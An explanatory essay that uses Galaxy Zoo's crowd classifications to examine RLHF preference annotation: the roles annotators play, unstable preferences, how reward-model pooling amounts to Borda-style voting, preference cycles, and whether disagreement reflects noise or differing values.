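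The prominence of a bulge is partly a convention. Galaxy Zoo 2 asked volunteers to choose between "none", "just noticeable", "obvious" and "dominant". Software can estimate that a bulge gives off, say, 20% of a galaxy's light, but no measurement can show whether 20% is "just noticeable" or "obvious". Another team could draw the line elsewhere without making a mistake.

Researchers can still test whether people apply a convention to the right feature. Willett and colleagues edited images of about 95 galaxies, adding a bright point near the centre of each that people might mistake for a bulge. The point resembled the glow around a feeding black hole. They made 15 versions of each image, in three colours and five brightnesses, and didn't tell volunteers during classification which images they had altered. Any increase in votes for a bulge would be an error, because the researchers had added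 only a point of light.

Some conventions are also more useful than others. The traditional diagram of galaxy types places lenticulars between ellipticals and spirals, which suggests that all lenticulars have large bulges. Cappellari and colleagues found that fast rotators, most of which are lenticulars, have the same range of bulge sizes as spirals, so they proposed a diagram with fast rotators and spirals in parallel rows.

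### The same question for preferences

A choice between two chatbot replies can involve similar kinds of judgement, plus one that galaxy labels don't have.

| What the label is about | Galaxy | Chatbot reply | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | Is it a rotating disc? | Is the drug dose right? | A measurement or reliable reference |
| A feature that is hard to see | Is there a faint bar? | Does the program have a bug? | A deeper image, or running the program |
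| A convention | Is the bulge "obvious"? | Does 300 words count as "long"? | An agreed definition |
| What people want | – | Is the longer reply better for this reader? | Only the wishes of the people concerned |

Astronomers can settle what counts as an "obvious" bulge by choosing a definition, because the label doesn't affect the galaxy. A developer can define "long" in the same way, but someone who wants a short answer still won't be happy with a long one.

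If two annotators disagree about a chatbot's reply on vaccination, one may know more than the other, or they may want different things from a chatbot. Before choosing how to combine the votes, the developer has to decide whether they are meant to identify a correct answer or to measure what people want.

### Three roles for an annotator

The philosopher Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons for an AI system's designers to act on an annotator's judgement. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have the authority to decide, as representatives of the public.

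An annotator might be asked whether a chatbot should repeat an offensive word from a song. If their role is to extend the designers' judgement, they consider what the designers would say. If it is to give evidence about community views, they consider whether people would be offended. If they have authority, they decide whether the chatbot should be allowed to say it. The same person could reasonably give a different answer in each role.

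Most of Coyne's advice on running a project follows from these roles.

| Role | Whom to choose | Is agreement a sign of quality? | How to combine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Yes | Usually one winning answer |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Yes | Usually one winning answer |
| Evidence about community views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | No | Keep the share for each answer |
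| Authority to decide | A random, representative sample | No | By a rule that people have reason to accept as fair |

When annotators stand in for the designers, their disagreement is noise in estimating what the designers want, and the designers can overrule anyone. When annotators report on a fact, agreement suggests that they are right, and the majority answer can be more accurate than those of individual annotators. When they represent a divided community, however, the developer wants to measure the division, so removing dissenters would distort the result.

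The role also affects whether the majority should decide. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to justify when people vote on many issues and those who lose on one can win on another. A group that always loses has less reason to accept the result, so developers might give its votes extra weight. That would make no sense if the votes were evidence about a drug dose.

Published projects have given annotators different roles. Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained with human feedback, in the first group. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Researchers at Anthropic mostly let annotators decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not select them for agreement. Coyne interprets this as treating the annotators as a source of evidence.

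Problems arise when a project mixes conflicting roles. A developer may want to learn what the public finds offensive but drop annotators who disagree with the staff. Vague instructions have a similar effect, because some annotators will guess at company policy while others give their own opinion. A company might also say its chatbot reflects the public's judgement when its staff have kept control, which would hide who is responsible for the results.

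Coyne recommends separate procedures for different questions: the designers' judgement for style, evidence for facts and offensiveness, and representative authority for political controversies. Developers would still have to decide how much weight to give each when they conflict. In Coyne's example of a political controversy, the public helps decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer, but their opinions don't change who won.

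Galaxy Zoo's volunteers mainly gave evidence about facts. Their votes couldn't change a galaxy's shape, so the astronomers didn't need a representative sample of the public. The volunteers also extended the astronomers' judgement in one respect, by using categories the astronomers had chosen. Coyne allows for annotators to play both roles, since designers may want them to follow an outside standard instead of the designers' opinions. Astronomers, for example, should accept a sharper image that contradicts their own classification.

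Galaxy Zoo published vote fractions for factual questions, which differs from the approach in the table. The fractions were useful because they also helped show how clear each picture was. A developer can likewise keep the spread of votes on a factual question without treating every answer as equally valid.

### Answers without a stable preference

All of these roles require annotators to have a view to report, or at least to form one that lasts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that annotators often do neither. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, partly to be cooperative. Many give a different answer when asked again months later. People also form preferences on the spot, using whatever the question brings to mind.

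The researchers looked for both effects in two public datasets with 100-point scales. In PRISM, where people rated chatbot replies, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%). In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful a request was, the scores differed by that much in 36% of 673 pairs, although some of those requests did differ in harmfulness.

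They then examined 44 cases from PRISM in which a person had given inconsistent scores to identical exchanges. They judged that 25 showed no real preference. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 14 cases, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One annotator gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. These figures don't show how common such answers are, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent.

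Wording also affected ratings. For three pairs of PluriHarms requests that meant the same thing, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the maximum harm score to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and zero to the same request in different words.

These inconsistencies did not cancel out. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests. Part of this may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The study did not test whether removing the least consistent annotators would improve a reward model.

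Inattention is the simplest explanation for the inconsistency and must account for some cases, but Ghafouri and colleagues report that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. They also accept that many annotators have real preferences, especially when one reply is clearly better. Someone who picks the same reply three times out of four has a weak preference, which a reward model can reasonably learn.

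The comparison with galaxies is weakest when raters have no opinion. A volunteer who guesses at a blurred galaxy is still guessing about a real object, and other volunteers' votes can correct the guess. If people with no opinion rate a greeting, their average may stabilize as more of them rate it, but it measures only how they use the scale.

Annotators can each be consistent and still be answering different questions. One may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting. Each would repeat their own labels if asked again, and clearer instructions might remove their disagreement.

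### What pooling does

Even if annotators have stable but different preferences, standard training gives each reply a single score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the resulting ranking follows the Borda count, a voting rule that here ranks replies by their average chance of being preferred to another reply.

For example, 100 people compare three replies to someone who has quarrelled with a relative. Reply A advises cutting off contact, B advises a frank conversation, and C advises waiting. Sixty people prefer A, then B, then C. The other forty prefer B, then C, then A. The table gives the share of people who would choose each row's reply over each column's. The last column shows the Bradley–Terry scores that best fit these shares, with C set to zero.

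| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A is the first choice of most people and beats each rival by 60 to 40. Voting theorists call an option that beats every rival a Condorcet winner. But B has the highest average and therefore the highest score, so reinforcement learning would push the language model towards B. The fitted scores imply that only 42% of people prefer A to B, although 60% do. More votes would not correct this, because the table already uses everyone's exact preferences.

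*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of the general result. At the best fit, each reply's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering its score would improve the fit. A reply with a higher score has a higher average predicted win rate, so the scores rank replies by their average actual win rates. The proof assumes unlimited votes and a reward model that can give each reply any score.

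The outcome also depends on how developers process the votes. If they replace each split vote with a majority label before training, A wins two contests, B wins one and C wins none, so A now gets the highest score. Halpern and colleagues identify this as another voting rule, Copeland's. Soft labels, which keep the vote shares, favour B. The choice between these labels affects accuracy on a factual question, but here it also determines whose preference wins.

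The winner also depends on which replies are compared. Suppose the language model writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and developers draw pairs at random from its output. If a reply compared with itself counts as a tie, A now averages 0.54 and B 0.49, so A wins although nobody's preferences have changed. Developers could therefore change the winner by accident when they adjust how the model generates replies. Many near-identical replies can also raise or lower the scores of the others.

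Annotators could also gain by misreporting their preferences, whereas Galaxy Zoo's volunteers had little to gain from lying about a galaxy. If every pair were compared equally often and the sixty people who prefer A pretended to like B least, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

B's victory may still be reasonable, because forty people rank A last and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda tends to favour broadly acceptable options, although critics object that these can be bland.

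Comparisons alone don't show how much people care, and Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only comparisons can always identify the option with the higher average benefit. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most users come from richer families and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. Suppose that including this information reduces the benefit to each of 80 students by 1 unit and increases it by 10 units for each of the other 20. Including it gives a net gain of 120 units, but 80 of the 100 students would prefer the answer without it.

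They also proved that the usual pooling method ranks replies by average benefit if people's scores vary around the average in the same way for every reply, and independently from one reply to another, except under some unusual patterns of variation. This condition is close to the traditional assumption of random error around a shared judgement. It fails when the same group consistently wants something different.

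Hidden differences can also come from the question annotators were asked. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons. In half of these, annotators chose the more helpful reply, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one. The models were then tested on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful reply higher 52% of the time, one trained on the harmlessness data 4%, and one trained on both 25%. The combined model had no information about which question each annotator had answered, so it blended the two criteria.

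Their alternative predicts a range of scores for each reply, so the developer can favour replies whose low-end scores are still good. The better of two versions preferred the harmful reply 13% of the time and was 66% accurate on helpfulness, compared with 68% for the ordinary combined model. The method helped without using information about which question each person had answered, but it did worse than the harmlessness model on the harmful prompts.

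### Choosing a voting rule

Social choice theory is the study of how to combine people's preferences into a decision. Its supporters argue that AI developers already use voting rules without having chosen them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences implies some rule for making a collective decision. Developers should therefore choose the rule openly and be able to defend it.

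Social choice theory also shows that, for some sets of rankings, whichever reply a rule picks, a majority will prefer another. Suppose a third of people rank three replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

No set of scores can match those votes. In the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority requires a gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, between two scores. A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A. These gaps add up to 2.08, but they would have to add up to zero because the comparisons start and end at A.

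In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) used this example to show that making a reward model more detailed can create a new problem. A model that cannot distinguish A from C must score them equally, so it misses a real preference, but a model that can distinguish all three replies has to fit the circle, which is impossible. In experiments with simulated data and three real datasets, models with an intermediate level of detail often fit best. More detail usually helps a network detect a galaxy's bar, but it can't make conflicting preferences fit on one scale.

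Reward models can also fail in a simpler way. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model with limited flexibility can rank one reply above another even when every annotator prefers the other. This can happen because the model scores all replies using the same few features, and fitting other comparisons may reduce the total loss more. Unlimited flexibility would remove this problem, but a model needs some restriction to judge replies it hasn't seen.

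One alternative to a single score is a "maximal lottery", which chooses replies with probabilities set so that no other mixture would win more than half its comparisons against it. In the three-way circle, it would give each reply a third of the time. In the quarrel example, it would always give A, because A beats both others. Halpern and colleagues report that, in the worst case, this method comes as close to the greatest average benefit as any rule using anonymous comparisons can. By the same measure, standard reward learning does at least about twice as badly when people's choices closely follow their preferences.

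These results don't show which rule is fairest, because two people can agree on the mathematics and still choose different rules if one wants the majority's favourite and the other wants a broad compromise. Voting theory also usually assumes a short, fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot can write an enormous number of replies and changes as training continues. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that a fair rule for combining preferences is of little use if people's answers don't reflect their preferences.

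### Several truths at once

Anthropologists studying the shared beliefs of unfamiliar communities faced a similar problem, because they had no answer key and didn't know which people were well informed. Cultural consensus theory, which *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) describes, estimates a community's shared answers and each person's knowledge of them at the same time. It also sets out when agreement is a sign of knowledge.

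This is close to the Dawid–Skene model used for crowdsourced labels, but later versions allow more than one set of correct answers. A commenter on a blog post about alignment described the approach as Dawid–Skene with a mixture of truths. If seventy people like short replies and thirty like detailed ones, a model that assumes one set of correct answers treats the thirty as unreliable, while a model that allows two can rate both groups as reliable and still identify a few careless people in each.

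*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) extends the method with a neural network to predict each group's beliefs about things nobody has rated. The researchers report that it works even when each person answers few questions. That could make it practical for preference data, though their examples were people's views on subjects such as leaders and new technology.

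Two scores also solve the fitting problem in the quarrel example. One reward model can rank the replies A, B, C and represent 60% of people, and another can rank them B, C, A and represent the other 40%. Together they reproduce every percentage in the table, which no single score could do. Halpern and colleagues describe methods for learning a small set of such reward models. The chatbot could then offer several replies, match the reply to the user, or look for a statement that both groups accept.

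"Truth" here means only what a group agrees on. If a group agreed on a dangerous drug dose, the model would record that dose as the group's truth. The method also provides no way to choose which group a chatbot should follow when it has to behave the same way for everyone, for example in refusing a request.

### Noise or a difference in values

Many preference labels can reasonably be treated as attempts at a right answer. People often disagree because one of them has missed an arithmetic mistake, trusted an invented source or misread the question. Treating these disagreements as differences in values would leave the errors in place, and could give users an answer they would reject if they knew more. Even an argument about tone may depend on a fact, such as whether a worried patient's symptom is dangerous. A developer who rejected the idea of correct answers would have no reason to prefer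 a doctor's judgement of a medical reply to anyone else's.

The opposing case is that treating a difference in values as noise misunderstands what is being measured. A galaxy's bar exists even if a volunteer misses it, so astronomers can say how far the vote was from the truth, but when students need different advice, there may be no single correct ranking to judge their choices against. The combined score depends on who answered and which replies they compared. Recruiting more students from poorer families could reverse the vote on grant information, whereas recruiting different volunteers would not change whether a galaxy has a bar. Calling the average "human preference" also hides that someone decided whose preferences to count.

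Each argument is right about some labels, and developers can test which applies. They can give annotators better evidence, as astronomers do with deeper images, and see whether disagreement shrinks. If people change their minds after running a program or checking a source, they were probably disagreeing about a fact. If they remain divided but each makes the same choice again later, they more likely differ in their values or in how they understand the question. Asking for their reasons can help distinguish those two. If their choices change at random, there may be no preference to learn.

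The test can't separate every case, because people sometimes reject good evidence and sometimes share a mistaken belief. Many replies also raise questions of both kinds. Annotators might check a medical reply and agree that it gives the right dose, but still disagree about whether it should have told the patient to see a doctor first.
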